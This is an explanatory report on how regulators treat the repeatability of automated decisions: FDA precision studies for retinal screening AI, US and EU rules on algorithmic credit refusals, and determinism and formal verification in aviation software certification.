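A lower limit of 75.8% corresponds to n = 12, but the summary doesn't state what the 12 are. In the comparison between camera models, the lower limit of 94.0% corresponds to n = 60, twice the 30 eyes that EyeArt flagged with both types of camera. This suggests that n is the 2a in the formula for APA, which counts each agreeing pair as two. If so, the 12 represent six agreeing pairs, which came from at most six eyes and possibly as few as two, because three operators produce three pairs for each eye.

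Even 12 independent results would be weak evidence. If the true agreement were 90%, a perfect 12 out of 12 would still occur 28% of the time. These results were not independent, and according to the FDA summary, the Wilson method does not account for correlation between eyes. If the data amounted to four independent results, the lower limit would be 51%. To raise it to 95%, a manufacturer would need 73 independent results that all agree, and to raise it to 99%, 381.

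Large numbers are hard to get because severe disease is uncommon. In the accuracy analysis, only 31 of 336 eyes had vision-threatening retinopathy. A study that enrols ordinary patients will therefore have the least data on the people for whom errors are most serious. Recruiting people with the disease, as IDx did for half of its precision study, partly solves this problem.

### New photographs and identical files

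In both studies, each repeat began with a new photograph, so the results include variation from the camera, the operator and the patient as well as any from the software. The software is less likely to vary. EyeArt and IDx-DR both analyse the image with AI algorithms, which in EyeArt include deep neural networks. A network with fixed parameters performs the same calculations on the pixels each time, without the random sampling used in language models, so the same version would normally give the same result on the same file. The rule describes the algorithm in such devices as "adaptive", but IDx treats improvements as product changes and has a protocol for deciding which ones require a new FDA filing.

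The precision studies therefore mainly measured how much the photographs varied and how often that variation changed the result. This is more relevant to patients than the repeatability of the software alone, because a patient who returns to the clinic will have new photographs taken. But neither summary reports a test in which the software processed identical files more than once. The manufacturers may have run such a test during routine software testing.

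Eyenuk ran stored photographs of 1,310 eyes from an earlier study through the new version of EyeArt to compare it with the old version. Among the 1,068 eyes with no more than mild retinopathy, the old version cleared 922 and the new version cleared 920. The summary reports only these totals, so it doesn't show how many eyes got a different result. It could be only two, or as many as 102 if 50 changed in one direction and 52 in the other.

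A test on identical files would be cheap and require no patients. If the results all agreed, an evaluator could attribute the variation in the precision study to the photographs. The test matters more for generative devices, on which the FDA (2026) invited public comment in August, because their answers may vary for the same photograph.

### Precision in other medical tests

The liver iron rule, 21 CFR 892.1001, is more explicit about precision than the retinal rule. It requires the manufacturer to demonstrate the "bias, precision, repeatability, and reproducibility" of the measurements. The rule, listed under *Diagnostic Devices* in the radiology part of the eCFR, covers software that calculates liver iron concentration from magnetic resonance images. Doctors use the result to decide whether certain patients with thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, need the drug deferasirox. Like the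 retinal rule, this one sets no numerical limit. Its terms are easier to apply because the software produces a number on a continuous scale, so a manufacturer can report an ordinary standard deviation.

Clinical laboratories have a more standardised approach. In the classic design from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) guideline EP05, a laboratory tests the same material twice in each of two runs a day for 20 days. From the 80 results, it can separate variation within a run from variation between runs and between days. Neither retinal summary reports variation between days. A laboratory can divide a blood sample into portions and freeze them, but repeating an eye examination for 20 days would be a lot to ask of a patient.

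The FDA gave more general advice on precision in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance issued that January. It was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA had made finalising it a top priority for fiscal 2027, after placing it on a lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Even the final version will be a non-binding recommendation.

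In the draft, the FDA defines repeatability and reproducibility much as metrologists do. It suggests summarising them with the standard deviation of the model's underlying score and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. As with credit scores near a bank's cutoff, the spread of the score alone doesn't show how often the decision changes, and the coefficient of variation can be higher for an eye whose result changes less often. Suppose the software flags any eye with a score above 0.5, and scores vary between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.02. An eye with an average score of 0.04 has a coefficient of variation of 50%, but its result will practically never change. At an average of 0.5, the coefficient is only 4%, but the result will change about half the time.

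The draft also warns about quality filters like the one that rejected five image sets in the IDx-DR precision study. A stricter filter can make a device look more accurate by discarding difficult cases along with poor photographs. The FDA recommends reporting the share of cases that the filter rejects and recalculating performance as if the model had got all of them wrong. In IDx-DR's main study, the software returned no result for 38 people because of image quality. Ten of them (26%) had more than mild retinopathy, close to the 24% among people who got a result. The filter does not seem to have removed a disproportionate number of people with the disease, though this doesn't show whether the excluded people's eyes were harder to classify.

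The FDA accepts that some diagnostic devices don't need a precision study. Repeating the test may expose the patient to more radiation or another invasive procedure, and a monitor that tracks a changing condition never measures the same state twice. Neither reason applies to running a stored image through the software again.

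## Credit decisions: explaining, recording and repeating a refusal

A person refused credit by a US lender has a legal right to learn why, but no right to a decision that would be the same if repeated. The main federal rule is Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took it over from the Federal Reserve in 2011 and republished it as *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). It does not mention repeatability or require a lender to process an application twice. Any such requirement would have to follow from its rules on how lenders validate scoring systems, explain refusals and keep records.

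Suppose Dana Reed applies to a bank for $8,000 to repair her roof, and the bank's software refuses her. The bank has 30 days from receiving her complete application to tell her.

### What makes a scoring system sound

Regulation B, as Lexaris reproduces it, describes a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically" from key attributes of the applicant and the transaction. To qualify as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", the system must meet four conditions. Its developers must have used data comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period. They must have designed it to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business purposes, such as limiting bad debts. They must have developed and validated it by accepted statistical methods. The lender must revalidate it periodically and adjust it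 when its predictive power declines.

A lender may treat age as a predictive factor only in a system that meets the definition, as the Federal Reserve (2010) told Congress. According to BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B*, a lender that ignores age can lawfully automate its decisions with a system that doesn't meet it. Regulation B then classes the system as "judgmental", a category that also covers a loan officer reading a file.

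The word "mechanically" comes closest to requiring repeatability, but a mechanical process can still be random, as a lottery draw is. Statistical validation doesn't guarantee repeatability either. Suppose the scores of people who repay average one standard deviation above those of people who default, with both groups normally distributed. A randomly chosen repayer then outscores a randomly chosen defaulter 76% of the time, a common measure of how well a score ranks people. If the software adds a random error to every score, with a standard deviation half that of the scores within each group, this figure falls only to 74%, and a validator might attribute the drop to a change in who applied. But if the bank approves the top half of applicants, two runs on the same applications will disagree on nearly one in five.

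### Whether the stated reason can be the true one

Dana's letter must give specific reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can request them, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains. The bank can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. Under the official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the bank actually considered or scored, and the bank may not omit any principal reason.

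With a conventional scorecard, the bank can compare Dana's points on each factor with the average for other applicants and report the largest shortfalls. The commentary accepts an average taken either from applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark or from all applicants.

| Factor | Dana's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 20 | 30 | 45 |
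| Debt relative to income | 35 | 50 | 55 |
| Payment history | 60 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 115 | 145 | 175 |

Dana falls furthest short on debt when compared with applicants who barely passed, but on time in her job when compared with all applicants. The bank could lawfully list either reason first in its refusal letter, so even a perfectly repeatable refusal does not have a single main reason. But both reasons describe real shortfalls, and Dana would fail again if the bank reran her file.

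A language model used in place of the scorecard might approve Dana's file on 60% of runs. If Monday's run refuses her and the letter cites her debt, the debt may well explain why her chance of approval was 60% and not 95%, but it can't explain why that run ended in a refusal, because her debt would have been the same in a run that approved her.

The bank has a reasonable defence. It must explain the decision it actually made, and the commentary doesn't require it to describe how or why a factor counted against her. If the model did weigh her debt on Monday, the letter is accurate.

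The defence looks weaker when the randomness is explicit. Imagine a scorecard that adds a random number between −20 and 20 to every total. Dana has 150 points before the draw, draws −15 and fails with 135. The random number is now a factor that the system scored, and without it she would have got the loan. Under the commentary, the bank must disclose the actual reason even if its relation to creditworthiness is unclear, so the letter would have to mention the random adjustment. The bank seems to owe Dana the same candour when the randomness comes from how a model's words are sampled. No court seems to have ruled on the question. The more persuasive reading is that the debt is a true but incomplete reason, and that the bank has left out the role of chance, which Dana would most want to know about.

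The number of letters with this defect depends on how many cases are close. A system that always refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants and decides another 200 by coin toss sends about 400 refusals, about 100 of them to the coin-toss group. A second run would approve about 50 of the 400 refused applicants.

In a judgmental system, the commentary ties the reasons to what "the person making the decision" reviewed, but when a language model decides autonomously, there is no such person. The model might also refuse Dana on every run but give her debt as the reason on one run and her employment on another. A test that recorded only approvals and refusals would miss the change in reasons.

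### What the bank must keep

For consumer credit, Regulation B requires the bank to keep the application, other recorded information it used in the evaluation, and a copy of the notice for 25 months after notifying the applicant. A reviewer can use these records to check that the debt figure the letter is based on matches Dana's file.

Replaying the decision would also require the exact version of the model, the instructions the bank gave it, its settings and the random seed. Regulation B doesn't name any of these. A regulator could argue that the instructions count as recorded information used in evaluating Dana, but that is harder to argue for the model itself. The retention period is also shorter than the five years Dana has to sue under the Act, so the bank could lawfully discard her file before she sues, unless it has learned of an investigation or lawsuit.

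### What the CFPB has changed

Two CFPB circulars used to explain how the duty to give reasons applies to complex software. In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB told lenders using complex algorithms, including AI, that they must still give specific reasons, as Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents* notes. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders not to pick reasons from the regulation's sample forms unless they were the real ones. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal did not change the regulation's own duty to give reasons.

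The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons: the rule eliminates liability for disparate impact, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special-purpose credit programmes.

The loss of disparate-impact liability matters for repeatability. Regulation B defines discrimination as treating one applicant less favourably than others, but prohibits it only on certain grounds, such as race, sex or age. If Dana and a neighbour submit identical files and only the neighbour gets a loan by chance, the prohibition doesn't apply, because chance is not one of those grounds. Under the old effects test, a practice could be unlawful without any intent to discriminate if it harmed a protected group disproportionately and the lender couldn't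 justify it. If a model gave inconsistent decisions mostly to applicants with short credit histories, and most of those applicants were recent immigrants, that test would have given them a possible claim.

That claim may return, because the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued over the rule in Washington in May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend it, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second suit in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). For now, lenders must follow the amended version.

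Some states go further than federal law. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The right to correct data is more useful when decisions are repeatable. If the model can decide the same application differently each time, and it approves Dana after she corrects her income, neither she nor the bank can tell from that one run whether the correction changed the decision.

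### Bank supervisors' guidance on models

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation supervise how banks manage their models. Their current guidance dates from 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 of 2011 and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

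SR 26-2 describes three parts of validation, none of which requires running the same credit application through the model twice. To assess conceptual soundness, experts examine the model's design, assumptions, data and developmental testing. In outcomes analysis, the bank compares the model's outputs with what later happened, such as whether borrowers repaid. In ongoing monitoring, it checks whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change.

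Outcomes analysis is particularly poor at detecting random refusals. If Dana doesn't get the loan, the bank never learns whether she would have repaid it. Some borrowers approved at random will default, but the bank will see only a somewhat higher default rate, which could have many other causes.

SR 11-7 told banks to demonstrate that a model was "robust and stable" and to check how small changes in inputs affected its outputs, because unexpectedly large effects could indicate instability. It also called for strict control of the code, with a log of every change. The equivalent testing passage in SR 26-2 suggests trying the model on new data and comparing alternative assumptions, but it doesn't mention stability or small input changes. Even SR 11-7 did not require a model to give identical outputs when rerun on the same inputs, probably because the models banks used in 2011 would nearly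 always have done so.

The new guidance is also explicitly non-binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), rescinded 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

In footnote 3, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from their guidance, calling it "novel and rapidly evolving". (An agentic system carries out tasks in several steps, often using other software.) Their definition of a model also excludes deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The guidance therefore mostly covers statistical software that, once trained, always gives the same answer to the same input. It omits the systems for which a repeatability test would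 be most informative.

The agencies said in April that they would "in the near future" ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. No such request seems to have appeared by the end of November. On 4 November, the OCC published a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the term the US government adopted for AI that autumn. The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses. The OCC explains that it applies more to generative and agentic systems because SR 26-2 covers the rest.

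According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework allows banks to adapt validation to a system's "non-determinism" and to set monitoring thresholds based on its "expected variability". A bank can't set those thresholds without knowing how much its system's outputs vary, so an examiner has good reason to ask for repeated runs. But the framework creates no obligations for banks, and an examiner who asks for a disagreement rate has no official limit to compare it with.

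### Two rulings of the EU Court of Justice

European law addresses credit refusals through data protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a negative assessment of her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

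The ruling places decision authority with the company that in practice settles the outcome, even if another company sends the letter. The Court also referred to safeguards in the GDPR's preamble, including appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and measures to minimise the risk of errors. These safeguards could imply a limited duty of repeatability, because conflicting runs can't both be right, so an avoidable conflict means an avoidable error. The Court did not go that far, and nothing in the case suggested that SCHUFA's scores varied between runs.

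In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the credit agency had to give her an intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or court, which would weigh her right of access against the agency's interest in secrecy. The Court suggested that an agency might explain how far a change in the person's data would have altered the result.

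Telling an applicant what would have changed the result works only if the data determine the result. "You would have been approved with €200 less debt a month" is informative if a fixed scorecard made the decision. But if a language model approves her 60% of the time with her present debt and 80% of the time with €200 less, the agency would have to tell her that the lower debt raises her chances by 20 percentage points, and that trying again with the same debt might also have worked. An agency that described only the effect of the debt would not be describing the procedure it actually applied. Of the duties considered here, the duty to explain gives an applicant the best argument for disclosure of a disagreement rate.

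### When the bank retrains its model

A bank can avoid variation between runs by using a conventional model with fixed parameters. But it will retrain the model from time to time, and regulators encourage this. Regulation B's definition requires adjustment to maintain predictive power, and under SR 26-2 a model that no longer performs as expected may need recalibration or redevelopment. If Dana applies again with the same file after the next update, the bank may approve her.

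A new model can decide some cases differently without being more accurate. Predictive multiplicity is the existence of several models that are about equally accurate but decide some individual cases differently. Suppose a bank tests three models on ten past borrowers, numbered 1 to 10, whose outcomes it knows. Model A is wrong about borrowers 3 and 7, model B about 5 and 9, and model C about 1 and 3. Each is 80% accurate, but A and B disagree about four of the ten borrowers, and all three models agree only about the five even-numbered ones.

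The share of cases on which two models disagree can be at most twice their average error rate, as with two runs of one system. Higher accuracy therefore leaves less room for multiplicity, but loan repayment is hard to predict, so considerable room usually remains.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) introduced the standard measures of the problem. They compare the most accurate model the developer can find with every competing model whose error rate is higher by no more than a chosen margin. "Discrepancy" is the largest share of people whose prediction would change if the developer switched to any single competing model. "Ambiguity" is the share whose prediction would change under at least one of them. If A is the starting model in the example, the discrepancy is 40%, from switching to B, and the ambiguity is 50%.

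Their experiments used linear classifiers, which are among the simplest models, to predict whether people would reoffend. One dataset came from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that US courts have used. They found a discrepancy of more than 17% and an ambiguity of 44% when competing models could be up to one percentage point less accurate than the best model. These are worst cases, because the researchers used optimisation software to search for the competing models whose predictions differed most. A bank that retrains its model normally is unlikely to end up with the one that differs most, so the 44% is not the chance that an update will change someone's result.

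Cooper and colleagues estimated something closer to that chance in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024). They drew many random samples of the training data, with replacement, trained a model on each and compared the models' predictions for the same person. Their measure, "self-consistency", is the probability that two of these models agree. It equals one minus the disagreement rate, calculated across separately trained models instead of repeated runs. In an illustration with 100 logistic regression models trained on COMPAS data, all the models agreed about one person but split almost evenly about another, whose prediction therefore depended on which sample the developer used.

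The study also covered German and Taiwanese credit records and US mortgage applications. In most of the standard datasets, error rates differed little between demographic groups once the researchers accounted for this arbitrariness, even before they applied any technique for making the models fairer. A lender that trains a single model and measures its fairness could therefore mistake a chance result of one training sample for a property of its method.

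Cooper and colleagues propose combining many models and declining to predict when self-consistency is too low. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, the system would decide only if at least about 85% of the models agreed. The bank would send other applicants to a loan officer or collect more information. Dana would at least know that her refusal didn't depend on one training sample. However, the officers who handle the close cases may be no more consistent than the models.

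Multiplicity, where many models are equally accurate, also lets a lender look for one that treats demographic groups more evenly with little or no loss of accuracy. The effects test gave lenders a legal reason to look for such a model. Two of the plaintiffs in the Washington case, BLDS and SolasAI, sell this kind of analysis.

### Whether an arbitrary refusal wrongs the applicant

A long-standing objection to arbitrary decisions is that they treat like cases differently. If Dana and her neighbour submit identical files and only the neighbour gets a loan, the bank can't point to anything about Dana that justifies the difference. Her complaint would stand even if both were poor risks and the bank should have refused them both.

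The principle is easier to apply to two runs of one model than to retraining. A bank that updates its model in July treats June and August applicants differently, but it also does so when it raises interest rates, and few people would call that unfair. The difference might be unfair if it came only from the sample of data used for the update. Still, every model is trained on some sample, and the bank can't consult all the models it might have trained.

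In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one firm does not usually wrong the person it affects, unless the firm has a special duty to decide otherwise. Lenders and employers have always used hunches and odd rules of thumb, and someone rejected by one can try another. Creel and Hellman see a moral problem when many institutions use the same algorithm, or algorithms trained on the same data, because the same quirk can then exclude a person from a whole field of opportunity.

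Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of the 100,000 creditworthy people who apply to all of them. They make 50,000 wrongful refusals in total, whether or not their errors are related. If the errors are independent, about one person will be refused by all five lenders, but if the lenders share a model, 10,000 people will be. Real lenders probably fall between these extremes, since they use different models but often buy data from the same few credit bureaus.

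This argument reverses the usual preference for consistency. Dana has some chance at the next bank if the system wavers on her file, but none if every bank uses the same perfectly repeatable system. This is not a reason for a bank to welcome noise, since lenders could avoid shared errors by using different models, each of them repeatable. Dana would also still have her complaint about her neighbour, whatever the other four lenders did. Creel and Hellman are most convincing about where the greatest harm lies. They are less convincing when they suggest that a single arbitrary refusal is usually harmless, because Dana may not have time to apply to four more banks before it rains.

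In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely on Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), Jain, Creel and Wilson go further and recommend deliberate randomness. They argue that people can have claims to a good even when there isn't enough for everyone. When those claims are about equally strong, or predictions are too uncertain to rank them, a strict ranking gives the good to some claimants and not others because of differences that may not be real. A lottery gives each of them a chance, and a weighted lottery can give better chances to people with stronger claims.

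Suppose a city fund can make 100 subsidised repair loans and gets 150 suitable applications. Fifty applicants are clearly in greater need than the rest, and the scoring model can't reliably separate the other 100. The fund could lend to the 50 in greatest need and draw lots among the others for the remaining loans, giving each a 50% chance. If it used a strict ranking instead, it would choose 50 of those 100 by margins smaller than the model's error, and might reject the same people again next year.

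An ordinary bank loan is different because the bank can usually lend to everyone who meets its standard. Refusing Dana at random doesn't free a loan for anyone else. Randomly approving an applicant who can't afford the repayments may harm that person. The case for a lottery is therefore strong for subsidised credit with a fixed budget and weak for most commercial lending.

Even where a lottery is appropriate, a language model's sampling is a poor way to run one. In the city's lottery, officials choose the odds, announce them and allow one draw per person. They can also truthfully tell a refused applicant that she was eligible but not drawn. When a model approves Dana 60% of the time, nobody has decided that 60% reflects the strength of her claim, and she can improve her odds by reapplying.

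### What a recorded seed adds

Recording the random seed solves the record-keeping problem if the bank also keeps everything else it needs for a replay and the replay reproduces the original output. It would not make the reason in Dana's letter any more complete.

The bank could instead use one fixed seed for every application. If the software then behaves deterministically, Dana and her neighbour will get the same answer to identical files, which meets the narrowest form of the complaint about like cases. But a trivial difference between the files, such as the spelling of a street name, could still change the model's answer. A fixed seed might even worsen the problem that concerns Creel and Hellman. If a vendor supplied the same model, instructions and seed to all five lenders, they would all make the same errors, which would otherwise have varied from lender to lender.

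A seed is most useful in an openly announced lottery, but only if the organiser commits to it before seeing the applications. Otherwise an official could try several seeds and keep one that favours a friend. If the friend has a 20% chance in each draw, ten attempts will produce at least one win 89% of the time, and any auditor who reruns the draw with the winning seed will get the same result.

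## Airborne software: why certification assumes the same input gives the same output

Makers of aircraft software don't repeat a passed test hundreds of times, because the way they develop the software gives them grounds to expect the same result every time. US lenders have less reason to skip repeat tests, yet they can refuse credit with software that nobody has ever run twice on the same file.

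The main standard is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (2011), from the US standards body RTCA. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, publishes the same text as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept the standard as a way to show that software is fit to fly. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, an applicant who takes this route should meet every objective for the software's level, which depends on the worst effect a failure could have.

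| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as losing the aircraft | 71 | Every condition must change a decision on its own |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision must come out both true and false |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement must run |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

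Suppose a warning computer must sound an alarm when the landing gear is up and either the aircraft is below 500 feet or the pilots have selected landing flaps. The developers break this requirement into more detailed ones and then write the code. They keep a record that links each requirement to its code and each piece of code to a requirement. Code without a requirement is a problem because nobody has stated what it should do, so no test can show that it is correct.

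Engineers derive the tests from the requirements, not from the code. Some tests use normal values, such as gear up at 400 feet, and others use abnormal ones, such as a failed height sensor. A structural coverage analysis then shows which code ran. At level A, the engineers must show that gear, height and flaps can each change the outcome, and four of the eight combinations are enough. With the gear up at 400 feet and no landing flaps, the alarm sounds. It stops if the pilot lowers the gear or climbs to 600 feet instead. Selecting landing flaps at 600 feet, with the gear still up, makes it sound again. If some code never runs, the engineers look for a missing test, a missing requirement or code that shouldn't be there.

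### What a passed test shows about later flights

The developers run the alarm test before certification, and pilots rely on the alarm years later. The test is evidence about those later flights only if the aircraft carries the same software on equivalent hardware and the situations the engineers chose represent the many they didn't. The software must also respond the same way whenever a situation recurs, which a single run can't establish.

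If the alarm sounded only 99% of the times it should, it would still pass a single test 99% of the time. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 occasions, the engineers would need about 3,000 consecutive passes. A program with 5,000 tests would need 15 million runs. Even that would be far too few for level A, because regulators want catastrophic failures to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this rate by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

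If software is deterministic, each test needs to be run only once. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes DO-178C and related standards as "grounded in the assumption" that deterministic testing can verify a system's behaviour. Yet none of DO-178C's 71 objectives is to demonstrate determinism. Reviewers instead look for faults that make ordinary programs behave inconsistently, such as reading a variable before it is set, so that its value depends on what the memory last held, or two tasks overwriting each other's data.

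The "same input" also has to include the software's internal state. If the alarm uses the average height over the last two seconds, the same reading can set it off on one approach and not on another. A test therefore has to reproduce the whole sequence of readings.

Configuration control adds another repeatability check. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), the developer must be able to regenerate the executable program from the archived source code before approval, and FAA engineers typically choose to watch. The same applies to parameter files, which change what a program does without changing its code. If the developer later moves the program to a different processor, the FAA expects at least a minimal set of tests to be rerun.

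### Identical values and bounded timing

In avionics, "deterministic" often refers to timing. In an older study of software tools, the FAA wrote that safety-critical real-time systems must provide "deterministic timing guarantees". To meet such a guarantee, a calculation must always finish within a known time limit, though the time it takes may vary from run to run.

Suppose an autopilot must send a new command to the elevator every 20 milliseconds. It runs on a multicore processor, where several cores run programs at once and share memory. The autopilot may take 8 milliseconds to calculate a command when the other cores are idle, and 17 to calculate exactly the same command when they are all fetching data. This variation is harmless if the calculation never takes longer than 17 milliseconds, but if it can take 23, the elevator will sometimes act on an old command even though the calculation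 was correct.

Under the FAA's advisory circular on multicore processors, AC 20-193 (2024), and closely matching EASA guidance, applicants identify the "interference channels" through which a program on one core can delay or disturb a program on another. They then prevent the interference or show that the software still meets its deadlines. Unless the processor keeps the programs robustly separated, the applicant has to test with all of them running, because a program running alone will look faster than it is in flight.

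Timing can also affect values. If two tasks use the same variable and their order isn't fixed, a delay of a microsecond can change the result.

AC 20-193 shows that certifiers can accept variation once somebody has bounded it. This works for timing because 17 milliseconds is close to 16. It is less helpful when a bank must approve or refuse an application, because those outcomes aren't close to each other.

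### When a tool can replace a manual check

Developers also use software to check software. An analysis tool can search a million lines of code for variables that the program reads before it sets them, a search that would take engineers weeks. RTCA's companion standard on tools, DO-330, requires developers to qualify such a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. FAS, a forum on aeronautical software, explains that this requirement also covers the tools that developers use to build or check other tools, except at the lowest qualification level.

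According to AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215*, three criteria in DO-178C determine how demanding a tool's qualification is. Broadly, a code generator can put an error into the airborne program, while an analysis tool can only fail to find one. For level A software, a code generator therefore needs the highest qualification level, while an ordinary checking tool needs only the lowest.

The usual definition of a deterministic tool comes from DO-178B, the 1992 edition, which covered tools before DO-330 did. It let developers qualify only tools that gave the same output for the same input in the same environment, for the same reason that applies to the landing gear alarm. To qualify the analysis tool, developers run it on sample programs with known faults. If it finds a fault today but might miss the same one tomorrow, the results don't justify skipping the manual review.

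Under a more flexible reading in a 2003 FAA order, a tool could count as deterministic even if its output varied, provided the developer could show that every possible variation was correct. For example, a test generator might produce a different set of tests on each run, as long as every set met the coverage target. The exception didn't cover tools that affect the final executable program.

Language models could have a place in certification on similar terms. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that AI tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. An engineer could let a language model draft a test procedure, get a different draft each time and check whichever draft she uses, but the model could not replace her check.

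### ACAS Xu: a repeatable network that can change its answer abruptly

A neural network that no longer changes after training, like those in retinal screening software, can meet the determinism requirement if the computer also performs the arithmetic in a fixed order. An avionics computer can do this, but a cloud server that processes language-model requests in varying batches may not.

The best-known example in aviation is a research version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of over 2 gigabytes, too large for many avionics computers. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options: no manoeuvre, or a weak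 or strong turn to either side. The system picks the one with the lowest score.

Structural coverage provides almost no information about a neural network. The program repeats the same arithmetic for every unit, so one test can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. But each of the 300 units in an ACAS Xu network either passes on a value or outputs zero, so one test exercises only one of about 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns.

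The advice can also change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. Suppose that at 3,000 metres a weak left turn scores 0.200 and a weak right turn 0.201, and that at 2,990 metres the scores are swapped. The network is repeatable at both distances, yet a 10-metre difference reverses the advice. Since distance sensors are slightly noisy, two measurements of the same situation could produce opposite advice.

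Any system that advises left in some situations and right in others must switch somewhere in between, as the original table does, so a sudden change is not necessarily a fault. The danger is that the network switches in the wrong place or gives bad advice in small regions between the test points. Even a grid of 10 billion points, with 100 values for each of the five inputs, could miss such a region.

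Formal verification can cover every input in a region. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017) treats the ACAS Xu networks as systems of equations and searches for an input that violates a property the network should have. Once the search has fixed which units are active, the equations are linear, and a standard method can determine whether they have a solution. The algorithm fixes a unit only when it has to, so it avoids trying every combination of active and inactive units. If no violating input exists, the property holds throughout the region. Otherwise, the algorithm returns an input that violates it.

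The researchers proved for 42 of the networks that they never advise "no manoeuvre" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. When the aircraft were far apart in altitude and the previous advice was a weak left turn, one network was supposed to repeat that advice or recommend no manoeuvre, but the researchers found at least one situation in which it did neither. The algorithm ran out of time on another property.

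They also tested how far the inputs could move from five chosen points before the advice changed. When each input could move by up to 0.05 on the network's internal scale, the algorithm found different advice near two of the points. When the limit was 0.025, it proved that the advice stayed the same around all five. A draft ISO/IEC standard calls this kind of input robustness "stability" and defines it as invariant output under "specified perturbations on input". The perturbations must be specified because the same network can be stable at 0.025 and unstable at 0.05.

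These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round their results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to construct images that misled networks a verification program had declared robust. EASA accordingly expects developers to show that moving a network from the training computer to the aircraft does not degrade its behaviour. If the developer later changes the aircraft's computer, the earlier certification does not automatically carry over.

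Small networks can be verified, but how to certify larger ones remains unsettled. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning for uses such as flight control and collision avoidance.

### Rules for machine learning in late 2026

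EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

The proposal classifies systems partly by their authority. Level 1 AI assists people, Level 2 AI can decide or act under human oversight, and Level 3 AI can operate with little or no human intervention. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings.

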